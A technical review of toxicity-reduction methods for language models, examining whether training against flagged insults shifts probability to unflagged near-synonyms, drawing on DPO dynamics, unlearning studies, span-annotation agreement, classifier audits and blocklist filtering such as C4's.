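These experiments used pairs of similar answers with no missing labels, so the fall from 74.4% to 33.4% is not an estimate of what happens to an unflagged "moron". They do show that a word's vector can determine whether the word becomes more or less likely, even when its meaning suggests the opposite. They also show that a score computed from the model before training can identify risky examples, though nobody has built such a score for flagged tokens and their near-synonyms.

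### Penalising answers that were already unlikely

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tested carry-over together with the squeezing effect, a term they introduced. They trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO and tracked the probability of responses that were not in the training data, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred and rejected answers.

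Rephrasings of the rejected answer lost probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred answer, but more slowly than the rejected answer itself. The suppression therefore carried over to different wording and was weaker for less similar wording, as expected from the shared vectors.

However, the rephrasings of the preferred answer also became less likely, as did every other response that Ren and Sutherland tracked. The probability moved to the text formed by choosing the model's most probable token at each step, whose log-likelihood rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Training had concentrated probability on what the model already favoured, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why such models start to repeat phrases.

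They blame the rejected answers, which came from a fixed dataset and so were ones the model would rarely have written itself. Penalising an output concentrates probability most when that output is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly attributes the problem in models that handle images and text to rejected answers that are "easy negatives". The concentration weakened when Ren and Sutherland trained the model on both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO, making both more likely. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the baseline's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%.

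This is a reason to label insults in the model's own output. A comment written by a person may contain an insult that the model would almost never produce after the same prefix. Penalising that insult there removes little harm, and the freed probability goes to the model's most likely next word, which could be an unflagged insult.

Ren and Sutherland also found that the models treated all of ChatGPT's responses as very similar to each other, however much they differed in meaning. So words that people use interchangeably, such as "idiot" and "moron", may not be similar inside a model.

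### Tests on paraphrases, aliases and translations

Unlearning research comes closest to testing carry-over directly. Researchers train a model to forget particular facts or texts, then ask it for the same information in other words. Much of this work uses TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, because researchers can train a comparison model that never saw the authors to be forgotten. Common methods include gradient ascent, also called negative likelihood, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes smaller updates on examples the model has already largely forgotten.

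Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* that probability moved from the targeted answer to paraphrases of it. In one case, the original model answered that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". NPO lowered the probability of that answer from about 0.98 to 0.06, and the model instead wrote "She mainly writes in English."

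To see whether this was typical, they collected alternative answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. The most probable ones were also the closest in meaning to the original answer. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, these answers at first gained probability as the targeted answer lost it. Gradient ascent later ruined the model's output altogether, but the gain lasted under NPO.

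This is a measured case of substitution, though of whole answers rather than insults. The most likely answers were also the most similar, so the experiment can't show whether likelihood or similarity determined where the probability went. When Li and colleagues also penalised the model's most probable alternative tokens, both the target and the alternatives became steadily less likely. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, this token-level version scored only 0.01 higher than NPO on the smallest model and the same on two larger ones, on a combined measure of forgetting and remaining ability.

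In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested 13 unlearning methods on rephrased questions and on questions that replace a name with an alias, such as "Charles Philip Arthur George" for "Prince Charles". They concluded that the methods mostly erase only the exact wording. The method that did best on aliases instructed the model to behave as if it had forgotten the subject, without changing its weights.

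Their figures don't clearly support that conclusion. On one TOFU test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model unlearned with gradient ascent still gave the correct answer a probability of 60% on rephrased questions, compared with 12% for a model that had not been trained on the facts. But it gave the correct answer 83% on the original questions, so it had forgotten little that could carry over to the rephrased ones. Wang, Jing and colleagues also report that unlearned models gave rephrased answers an average probability of up to 17.5%. The comparison doesn't include the model before unlearning, so that probability could be left over from before or could have risen during unlearning.

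Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, avoided this problem by stopping each method once the model had reached the same level of forgetting in the language used for unlearning. They then tested up to 173 other combinations of language and script. They scored forgetting from 0%, for no change, to 100%, for a match with a model that never learned the facts. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on facts to keep, SimNPO is a simpler variant of NPO, and RMU disrupts the model's hidden states on the material to forget.

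| Method | Same language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% |

On average, most of the forgetting carried over. The methods differ widely when the answer's language changes, which is the closer parallel to replacing "idiot" with "moron" because the model has to produce different tokens. GradDiff's forgetting carried over most broadly, but it made the answers even less likely than in a model that never knew them. Results also varied widely across languages. With RMU, only 18% of the other languages reached 90% removal, and in the worst language the model kept about three quarters of its access to the facts.

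Skow and colleagues also chose which languages to train on by measuring how similar the model's hidden states were for harmless sentences and their translations. They picked languages that together covered the rest well, which cut the access left in untrained languages by 7.8% to 27.3% compared with uniform selection. This supports the idea that carry-over follows shared representations, at least across languages.

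Even a change of script can block the spread of suppression. In one of their examples, the model unlearned a fact from Hindi questions written in Roman letters. The correct answer's probability fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for the Roman version of the question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the version in Hindi's usual script, which has the same words and meaning but different tokens.

Unlearning can also affect prompts that share a word with the forgotten material but have a different meaning. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) made models forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster and then asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered "L", but several of the unlearned models gave wrong or garbled answers. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, suggests a possible reason. It argues that gradient ascent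 leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model to treat the forgotten material in a prompt as a signal to suppress its answer. An innocent question that contains the right word may therefore trigger suppression, while a question about the forgotten material in a different script may not.

By analogy, training against "idiot" might reach "idiotic", which can share a token with it, more easily than "moron". No experiment here tested that.

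In the unlearning study *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 separate unwanted words, such as an author's birthplace, from general words in the same answer. When they applied NPO only to the unwanted words, the model's loss on the general words rose too, and its general ability still fell by 74%. They argue that a model can lower a token's probability either by lowering that token's logit or by raising all the others, and that NPO doesn't control which. Adding ordinary likelihood training on the general words kept their loss low and slowed the decline in general ability. In safety finetuning, the same training would also protect an insult that nobody flagged, because it would be treated as a general word.

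### When carry-over wins, and when substitution does

Training against a flagged word is more likely to suppress an unflagged one when the model represents the two words similarly and represents both differently from the acceptable alternatives. How the model learned the words may also matter. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) taught models facts either in one wording or in several paraphrases, and the facts learned in several wordings were consistently easier to unlearn. Insults that a model has often seen in the same sentences may be linked in a similar way, but this is a guess based on experiments with facts.

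Whether similar words are suppressed also depends on the loss. With negative likelihood or unlikelihood, a shared update can lower an unflagged word's probability at the flagged position. TNT's target and ordinary likelihood training on unflagged insults both counteract this.

Substitution is more likely when the unflagged word is already the model's second choice, especially under greedy decoding. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a "probability seesaw" in which gradient ascent and NPO push down the top token and the second most likely token takes its place. In Llama 2, where several tokens had substantial probability, the second choice became the top token after NPO, while gradient ascent went further and spread probability over random tokens. In Gemma, a single token dominated, so there was no strong second choice and the probability went straight to random tokens. Moderate training may therefore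 carry more risk of substitution than severe training, which avoids substitution only by making the text incoherent.

It's hard to predict whether training against a word will make its near-synonyms less or more likely, because the conditions for both are usually present. "Moron" resembles "idiot", so an update against one can also lower the probability of the other. But "moron" also fits the same place in the sentence, so it's often among the words most likely to gain the probability that "idiot" loses.

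## How complete are the labels, and how can the gap be measured?

How much near-synonyms like "moron" matter depends on how much harmful text the labels miss. Nobody can measure that exactly, because it would take a complete set of labels to compare against. The available evidence is indirect and comes from how often people highlight the same words and how well classifiers reproduce their highlights. As a rough estimate, a single annotator misses about a third of the harmful text, and a classifier trained on such labels probably misses more.

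### What people highlight

The span classifier that Zhang and colleagues used with TNT was trained on a dataset that Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues built for a research competition and describe in *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021). They started with about 30,000 comments from Civil Comments, a defunct commenting platform. A majority of at least three crowd workers had already judged each comment toxic. The researchers then asked workers, usually seven per comment, to highlight the word sequences that made it toxic. A worker who found the comment harmless, or thought all of it should be highlighted, ticked a box and highlighted nothing. In the final labels, a character counts as toxic if most of the workers highlighted it.

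The finished set has 10,629 comments. Most of the toxic spans are single words, and the most common ones, such as "stupid" and "idiot", occur hundreds of times.

To see how far workers agreed, Pavlopoulos and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of characters on which two workers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most characters are harmless. Two people who each highlighted a random 13% of a text would still agree on 77% of it. Kappa averaged 0.61 on a first sample of 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 on samples of up to 1,000.

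Kappa is hard to interpret directly, but it converts into something more useful. If two workers each highlight a share $q$ of the text, the second worker also highlights this fraction of what the first one highlighted:

$$1 - (1-\kappa)(1-q)$$

*Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) reports that toxic spans take up about 13% of a comment on average in the final labels. With $q$ at 0.13, a kappa of 0.61 means that a second worker highlights about 66% of what the first one highlighted, and a kappa of 0.55 means about 61%, so the second worker leaves out a third or more. The conversion is rough because workers don't all highlight the same amount.

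More recent annotators haven't consistently done better. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, trained students over three rounds before they labelled about 11,500 texts, but agreement on spans was only 0.55 on a similar scale. *MUTEX* (2026), which covers toxic spans in Urdu, reports a kappa of 0.82. But high agreement doesn't guarantee high coverage, because two people who follow the same narrow instruction can agree perfectly and leave the same insults unmarked.

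The competition labels are uneven from comment to comment. They mark "stupid" in "People make stupid decisions" but nothing in another comment that mentions "stupid people", and nothing in "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove". *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), a paper from one of the competing teams, gives two more examples. The labels mark "silly" in "You're just silly" but nothing in "They are silver spoon parasites". Another team's paper, *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), also found unmarked toxic words, though it describes such problems as not extremely common.

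Majority voting may explain some of the empty labels. Suppose three of seven workers highlight "despicable", three highlight "trash", and the seventh ticks the box for the whole comment instead of highlighting a word. All seven found the comment toxic, but no word has the four votes it needs, so the label is empty. Pavlopoulos and colleagues say that how they combined the workers' marks could be a factor, but they don't measure its effect.

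*WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* reports that 485 of the 7,939 comments in the training data, about 6%, have no marked span. Schouten and colleagues report a share of 19.7% in the test data, and it isn't clear why this is about three times as high.

### What classifiers find

Competing systems had to mark the toxic characters in 2,000 new comments. The organisers gave each comment an F1 score, which is high only if precision and coverage are both high, and averaged the scores. For a comment with no toxic span, a system got a full score if it marked nothing and zero otherwise. Of the 91 teams, the best scored 70.83% and the median team 67.58%. Marking characters at random scored 12.22%, while simply marking words from a list taken from the training labels scored 64.98%.

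Zhang and colleagues finetuned a small off-the-shelf neural network on the same labels. Its F1 was 65.1% on the training set, 59.5% on the validation set and 65.8% on the test set. The training score was not much higher than the others, so the model hadn't merely memorised its training examples. Either it was too simple for the task or the labels were too inconsistent to learn.

An F1 score is a poor guide to coverage. An F1 of 65.8% means coverage of only 49% if the classifier's precision is perfect, but coverage could be close to 100% if the classifier flags far too much. (This assumes that the F1 comes from overall precision and coverage, not from an average over comments.) Zhang and colleagues don't report precision and coverage separately, so readers can't tell from the paper which harmful words TNT had a chance to remove.

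Atil and colleagues do give both figures. They compared SpanBERT, a small language model that they finetuned on their labels, with general-purpose models that they simply prompted to find the toxic words, including these:

| Model | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, finetuned | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 79% | 65% |
| Llama 70B, reasoning version | 45% | 87% | 59% |
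| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 45% | 53% |
| o4-mini | 63% | 40% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66% | 22% | 33% |

The reasoning version of Llama 70B found the most, but more than half of its marks were wrong by the students' standard. GPT-4o also found more than SpanBERT, but almost half of GPT-4o's marks were wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and the ordinary Llama 70B each missed more than half of what the students had marked. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better.

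Atil and colleagues then used SpanBERT to mark the toxic spans in the other 287,000 or so texts in their dataset, and they suggest that the data could support work on reducing toxicity, including unlearning. A model trained on these labels would be affected by SpanBERT's omissions as well as the students'. If the students marked about two thirds of the harm, and SpanBERT finds 71% of what they would mark, its labels would cover about 47% of all the harm. The true figure could be higher, because some of the words counted as SpanBERT's false positives may be insults that the students overlooked.

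Coverage also drops on unfamiliar text. Schouten and colleagues trained BERT, another small language model, on the competition data, and it found 87.4% of the marked text in the competition's test comments. It found only 31.8% of the same text when they trained it instead on HateXplain, a set of labelled posts from Twitter and Gab. On HateXplain's own posts, coverage fell from 80.4% with HateXplain training to 45.9% with competition training. Part of the drop probably reflects different instructions to annotators, since the HateXplain annotators highlighted whatever could justify their overall verdict on a post. But running a span classifier on a chatbot's answers after training it on people's comments involves a similar change of text. Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this because their model had learned to write replies from Civil Comments too.

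### FineHarm: labels from a rule

Comments that people write are mostly short, and labelling long chatbot responses by hand is expensive. *From Judgment to Interference* therefore built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses, without any human word-level labels:

1. It started from 14,064 harmful and 29,564 benign responses, some from an existing dataset and some from a model without safety training. Three automatic moderation tools decided by majority vote whether a response was harmful.
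2. A language model split each response into sentences and labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless.
3. A filter kept only the harmful responses with at least one harmful sentence and the benign responses with none.
4. In every harmful sentence, a grammar tagger picked out the nouns, verbs and adjectives, and each of them received a harmful label.

About a third of the words in the harmful responses are flagged. One response in the dataset gives instructions for breaking into someone's email, starting with "Find the victim's email address". Under the rule, "find", "victim", "email" and "address" all count as harmful there, but it wouldn't make sense to suppress any of them in a chatbot that also helps people with their email.

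The researchers chose this rule after trying two other methods. In the first, they flagged words that an uncensored model found much more likely than a safety-trained version did. In the second, they asked GPT-4o-mini to make the response harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and flagged the deletions. They checked the results by hand and found neither method acceptable. They also trained a small monitor on each set of labels. Its average F1 was 97.9% with labels from the grammar rule, 92.8% with labels from deletion and 89.9% with labels from comparing the two models.

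However, these scores are for recognising harmful *responses*, so a rule that flagged the wrong words in those responses could score just as well. The paper doesn't compare its word labels with human ones, and it acknowledges that the rule may miss subtler kinds of harm.

The filter in the third step may also have removed some of the hardest cases. The number of harmful responses fell from 14,064 to 12,837. If the filter accounts for the whole drop, the language model found no harmful sentences in about 9% of the harmful responses.

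### Harm without a harmful word

Some text is harmful only as a whole. For example, the invented reply "Somewhere a village is missing you" calls the reader the village idiot without using the word "idiot". A person asked to highlight its toxic words has no good option. Pavlopoulos and colleagues told workers to highlight nothing in such cases. Atil and colleagues let annotators mark the entire sentence, which they did in 33% of the cases with a span label.

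Neither choice gives training a good target. Leaving the sentence unmarked treats it as acceptable text, and marking every word labels "Somewhere" as a harmful way to begin a reply.

"Somewhere a village is missing you" becomes an insult only at "you", since the sentence could have ended harmlessly with "its church bell". Labeling only that token would be the most precise, but few annotators would think of it, and the model could still write "a man like you" instead.

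Phrases have a milder version of this problem, because the first token of a harmful phrase may be harmless on its own. Suppose that after "What a", a model gives "piece" a probability of 10%, then continues with "of trash" a fifth of the time and with something like "of luck" the rest of the time. If an annotator marks "piece of trash", TNT would set the probability of "piece" to zero, because Zhang and colleagues treat a phrase as unwanted from its first token. This removes ten percentage points of probability, only two of which would have led to "piece of trash".

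Flagging only "trash" in "You piece of trash" would still let the model write "What a piece of luck". But nearly every likely word after "You piece of" is an insult, so if "trash" is unavailable, the model will probably write "garbage". Flagging the earlier word "piece" avoids this but also suppresses some harmless phrases. The best place for the flag therefore depends on what else the model was likely to say, which an annotator who sees only the finished text can't know.

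### Estimating what two annotators both missed

If two annotators label the same text independently, the overlap between their labels can be used to estimate how many harmful words both of them missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They mark and release one catch, then count how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose annotator A flags 200 harmful spans, annotator B flags 180, and 120 spans are in both sets. (These numbers are invented.) A found 120 of B's 180 spans, or two thirds. If A is equally good at finding all the other harmful spans, then A's 200 are two thirds of the total:

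$$\text{total} \approx \frac{200 \times 180}{120} = 300$$

Together the two annotators found 200 + 180 − 120 = 260 different spans, so about 40 are missing from both sets. Estimated coverage is 67% for A and 60% for B.

By the same reasoning, the 61% to 66% overlap between workers in the competition data is also an estimate of one worker's coverage. The figure of "about a third" missed comes from this estimate.

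Coverage depends heavily on how the annotators' marks are combined. Accepting a span that either annotator flagged covers 260 of 300, or 87%. Requiring both to agree covers only 120, or 40%. Some comments in the competition's training data had only two annotators, so a strict majority for those comments means both. Majority voting is reasonable for a benchmark, where a disputed mark would be unfair to the competing systems. For a training loss that treats every unmarked word as acceptable, accepting either annotator's flags may be better, though it also lets in more mistakes.

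The estimate assumes that the annotators miss spans independently, but they usually don't. Suppose the text contains another 100 harmful spans that neither annotator would recognise, such as slurs from a community they don't know. None of the three counts would change, so the estimate would still be 300 when the true total is 400. The annotators' combined coverage would be 65% rather than the estimated 87%.

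The estimate can be too low simply because some spans are harder to notice than others. If a dataset has 200 obvious insults that each annotator spots 90% of the time and 200 subtle ones that each spots 10% of the time, two annotators will on average flag 200 spans each and have 164 in common. The estimate is then about 244, when the true total is 400.

Mistaken flags, by contrast, raise the estimate. If 40 of the 80 spans that only A flagged are harmless, A found only 160 harmful spans, and the estimated total falls to 240, with 20 missed by both. A third person should therefore check the disputed spans before anyone calculates the total. After that check, shared blind spots are the main remaining error, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

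### When the same classifier labels and scores

Gaps in the labels are easier to overlook when the same tool makes the labels and measures the result, because anything it can't detect is missing from both. Zhang and colleagues used a toxicity classifier for both purposes, and in their summarisation experiment they did the same with an automatic check for invented details.

The invented audit below shows how much this can matter. It counts harmful words per 1,000 outputs before and after finetuning, and assumes that the classifier recognises every flagged word and none of the near-synonyms.

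| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged words | 80 | 8 | −90% |
| Unflagged near-synonyms | 20 | 35 | +75% |
| All harmful words | 100 | 43 | −57% |

The classifier measures a fall of 90%, but the true fall is 57%. If the near-synonyms had stayed at 20, the total after training would have been 28, a fall of 72%. So 18 points of the 33-point difference come from residual behaviour and 15, less than half, come from substitution.

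A classifier with poor coverage can still measure a change correctly if its coverage stays the same. Had both kinds of word fallen by 57%, the classifier would have reported 57% despite missing a fifth of the harm. The trouble is that training against a classifier removes the words it recognises and leaves the others. Here, the classifier's coverage falls from 80 of 100 harmful words to 8 of 43, or from 80% to 19%. In general,

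$$\frac{\text{reported harm after}}{\text{reported harm before}} = \frac{\text{true harm after}}{\text{true harm before}} \times \frac{\text{coverage after}}{\text{coverage before}}$$

This also affects comparisons between training methods, but less severely. Every loss in Zhang and colleagues' experiment used the same labels and the same scorer, so TNT's advantage on fluency and similarity to the original model stands. Its advantage on toxicity is less certain, because a loss that moved more probability to unrecognised insults would score just as well as one that didn't. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions of toxicity and invention are simplistic, and say they aimed to compare finetuning methods.

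### Do automatic scores match what people think?

A different classifier would avoid the circularity, but it has its own errors, and detoxification can make them worse. Welbl and colleagues found in 2021 that, after strong detoxification, human raters saw nothing toxic in many of the outputs that an automatic classifier still scored as toxic.

This error makes a detoxified model look worse than it is, the opposite of the error in the audit. Both errors can occur because, once training has removed the clear insults, most of the remaining text is of a kind the classifier never handled reliably. The classifier misses some of the harmful text and wrongly flags some of the harmless text.

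Atil and colleagues' results suggest that automatic scores still differ from human judgement. They tested Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity classifier, on 982 texts that their students had labelled, 47% of them as toxic. It matched the students' labels on only 50% of the texts. It flagged 77% of the toxic texts, but its precision of 48% implies that it also flagged about 75% of the harmless ones. Some of these false alarms must come from the low cutoff of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Atil and colleagues chose because it worked best on their validation data. GPT-4o matched the students' labels on 75% of the texts, and a small model finetuned on those labels matched on 79%.

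The 2025 test doesn't settle whether Welbl and colleagues' finding still holds, because it used social media posts and text from GPT-3, an older language model, and included no output from a model before and after detoxification. It does show that replacing one automatic judge with another isn't enough.

### What a sound audit needs

A convincing test for substitution would have four parts, none of them technically difficult:

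1. *A held-out list of near-synonyms.* Someone writes it before training and keeps it away from the annotators and the classifier. It should include spelling variants and insults of different strengths, since a mild word could give way to a slur. It can't be complete either, but its gaps will at least differ from those of the labels.

2. *Counts for each word, before and after.* Both models answer the same prompts, and the audit reports "moron" separately from "idiot". It should use random sampling as well as greedy decoding, which hides every word that isn't the model's first choice. Rare words need many outputs. In the invented audit, the rise from 20 to 35 is only about two standard errors if it comes from 1,000 outputs of each model, so it could nearly be chance. With 10,000 outputs at the same rates, it would be more than six. A single word that doubles from 2 to 4 per 1,000 would need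 the larger sample even to be noticeable.

3. *An independent judge.* A second classifier trained on the same competition labels would probably have the same blind spots, so the judge should have learned from different data. It should also score both sets of outputs at the same time. Atil and colleagues note that Perspective API sometimes changes without notice, which could look like an effect of training.

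4. *Human readers.* They are the best chance of catching insults like the one about the village. They should read a random sample of the outputs that the judge considers clean, without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose the judge passes 900 of 1,000 outputs and readers find harm in 4 of the 200 they check. Then about 18 harmful outputs are probably hidden among the 900. Doing this for both models shows whether the hidden share grew during training.

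## What do word lists catch, miss and wrongly remove?

A word list is the cheapest source of labels because it needs no annotators. A program compares text with the list and acts on every match. It misses every harmful word that isn't on the list, and it treats a listed word the same way whether the word appears in an insult, a quotation or a book title.

Developers use word lists in three ways, and a missing word has a different effect in each. Some filter training data, usually by deleting any document that contains a listed word. If the list includes "idiot" but not "moron", then "moron" stays in the training text. Others ban listed words during generation, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and makes "moron" more probable wherever the ban blocks "idiot". Lists can also label tokens for finetuning, where the effect on "moron" depends on the loss.

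### The list behind C4

The best-known example is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A wrong match does little harm there, because the user can type the rest of the word. The makers of C4, the web corpus that Welbl and colleagues later filtered further, used the list to delete every page that contained any of its entries, which include "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs.

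Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version built without the word list. That version has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, while C4 has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. The list therefore removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents average about 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for those that stayed, probably because a single listed word is enough to remove a document and long documents have more chances to contain one.

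Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The clusters show a page's topic but not how it is written, so some of the other 69% may still have been abusive.

The list also removed some people's English far more often than others'. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on tweets to estimate the dialect of each page:

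| Most likely dialect | Share of pages the list removed |
|---|---|
| African-American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

By this measure, only 0.07% of pages in the finished corpus are in African-American English. The removal rate implies that the share was only about 0.1% before the list was applied, so the list isn't the main reason the share is so low. The earlier filters, the web crawl itself or a dialect model built for tweets could each explain the low starting share.

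Pages with words for sexual orientations were more likely to be deleted than pages with words for other identities. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage. By their standard, the list correctly removed most of these pages, but it made enough mistakes that they recommend against using blocklists to build web corpora.

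*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* found that detoxified models also write worse after prompts that mention minority identities. The paper attributes this to spurious correlations in toxicity datasets, such as an identity term appearing often in text labelled toxic. It studied detoxification methods in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of word lists. But a list that contains an identity term makes the same mistake, because it flags every use of the term, including harmless ones.

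### What the list leaves in the training data

Deleting pages that contain listed words leaves behind hostile pages that don't use them. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, tried to find these with a language model. They wrote short statements of the views they wanted to remove, including one that asserts the inferiority of black people. They then used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to compute how likely each statement was to follow an excerpt from the beginning of each document. A high likelihood suggests that the document expresses similar views. They dropped documents that scored above a threshold, and the final dataset was 3.7% smaller than the original.

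They trained models with 355 million parameters on each version of the data and scored 5,000 outputs from each model with Perspective API. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Training data | Maximum toxicity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.93 | 67.99% |
| Word list | 0.88 | 62.19% |
| Word list, then likelihood filter | 0.78 | 67.54% |

Ngo and colleagues tested the likelihood filter only in combination with their word list, which they adapted from one at Carnegie Mellon University. The drop from 0.88 to 0.78 therefore shows what the filter adds to a list, but not whether it could replace one. Their "unfiltered" data also included C4, which already excluded every page containing a word on C4's own, different list, so their first row probably understates the toxicity of a model trained on raw text.

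Adding a second filter brought accuracy almost back to the unfiltered level, but the word-list model stayed at 61.89% when Ngo and colleagues finetuned it on the doubly filtered data. Something about that model's original training run may explain part of its low score. In a separate pair of smaller models, the word list reduced accuracy less, from 48.97% to 46.15%.

The likelihood filter also makes many mistakes. Eleven evaluators from the researchers' company read samples of documents and found that 9.43% of those it proposed to remove were harmful, compared with 0.66% of those it proposed to keep. But 83% of the documents it proposed to remove were harmless, and another 6% explained or opposed harmful views.

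Filtering the pretraining data also can't stop a model from learning insults later. T5, the model family used in most of Zhang and colleagues' TNT experiments, was pretrained on C4. Their T5 model still wrote some toxic replies after it was trained to answer online comments, presumably because the comments contained the language that C4's word list had removed.

### Banning words while the model writes

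Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, used the same list as C4's makers to block words in GPT-2's output. Their program split each listed word into tokens. Whenever GPT-2 had written all but the last token of a listed word, the program set that last token's probability to zero.

When a ban blocks "idiot", the remaining tokens share its probability in proportion to what they already had, as with TNT's target, so "moron" becomes more likely. Finetuning might offset this by also lowering the probability of similar words, but a ban can't, because it doesn't change the weights.

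Words made of several tokens cause a further problem. Suppose the model writes "moron" as "mor" and then "on". If "moron" is on the list, the ban blocks "on" only after the model has written "mor". The model might then produce "ons" instead, which completes "morons" unless the list also contains that word.

To test the ban, Gehman and colleagues took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, gave GPT-2 the first half of each, and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens from each opening. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API.

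| Method | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 33% | 88% | 48% |
| Word ban | 27% | 81% | 43% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 9% | 59% | 23% |

The ban helped only a little, although checking whether at least one of 25 continuations is toxic makes the improvement seem smaller than it is. If every non-toxic prompt had the same chance of a toxic continuation each time, a fall from 48% to 43% would mean that the chance fell from about 2.6% to 2.2%, or by about a seventh. On toxic prompts, it would have fallen by about a fifth. These conversions are rough because prompts differ a lot.

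Perspective API scores probably also make the ban look more effective than it is. Gehman and colleagues warn that the API relies heavily on swearwords and slurs, so deleting those should lower the score even when the sentence stays just as hostile.

PPLM, a method that adjusts the model's internal state while it writes, lowered the figure for non-toxic prompts to 17%. But it was so slow that Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 continuations per prompt. A toxic continuation is less likely to appear in a smaller sample, so the 17% can't be compared directly with the other figures.

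Their results don't show how much of the remaining toxicity came from unlisted insults and how much from hostile sentences without any insult. One hint comes from the 327 prompts that led every model they tested, including the detoxified ones, to produce text with a toxicity score of at least 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but some looked harmless and ended just after an opening quotation mark or partway through a set phrase such as "full of". After "full of", as after "You piece of", several rude words are likely to come next, so banning one leaves the others available.

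The ban also blocks harmless uses, so GPT-2 couldn't write "sex" in a sentence about chromosomes. A model trained on filtered data can still use such words if they appeared in other training data.

Welbl and colleagues replaced the word list with a classifier that rejects toxic outputs. They used a different classifier to score the results, which avoids the circularity described in the last section. They also filtered training documents by classifier score, but this didn't remove the problem either. With a cutoff of 0.2, the trained model still produced at least one toxic output among 25 continuations for 28% of non-toxic prompts and 63% of toxic ones.

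### Training against a list

A word list has one advantage over an annotator as a source of finetuning labels, because developers can also use it to penalize words that the model could have written but didn't.

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, built a training loss that does this:

1. Take a text. For this task they used toxic texts that GPT-2 had generated.
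2. At each position, keep the rest of the text fixed and compute how probable each alternative token would be there.
3. Treat the positions as independent, and compute the probability that the resulting text contains no listed word.
4. Train the model to raise that probability.

If every listed word were a single token, the loss would reduce to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log(1 - F_i)$$

where $F_i$ is the combined probability of all the listed words at position $i$. This is the unlikelihood loss with the whole list in place of one flagged token. Because it uses the combined probability, it pushes every listed word down, whereas separate unlikelihood terms for several words can push one of them up. But the formula still doesn't say which unlisted words gain.

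Ahmed and colleagues started with a list of profanity, slurs and swearwords and added a second version of each with a space in front, because GPT-2 encodes the two differently. Splitting these into tokens gave 871 different tokens that might be bad. Some are bad only next to certain others. For example, "mor" is harmless unless "on" follows. The loss therefore penalises sequences that complete a listed word, not every appearance of the 871 tokens. To save computing power, they considered only the 470 most probable toxic candidates and the 10 most probable others.

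They added this loss to SGEAT, an existing method that finetunes GPT-2 on the least toxic of its own outputs. They tested each model with and without a word ban, using Gehman and colleagues' prompts and the same measure, which is how often at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

| Model | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.11% | 67.27% | 24.85% |
| GPT-2 with ban | 27.92% | 57.86% | 19.56% |
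| SGEAT | 14.05% | 35.72% | 7.99% |
| SGEAT with ban | 10.73% | 27.05% | 6.17% |
| SGEAT plus list loss | 9.80% | 20.07% | 6.93% |
| SGEAT plus list loss, with ban | 9.20% | 18.71% | 6.55% |

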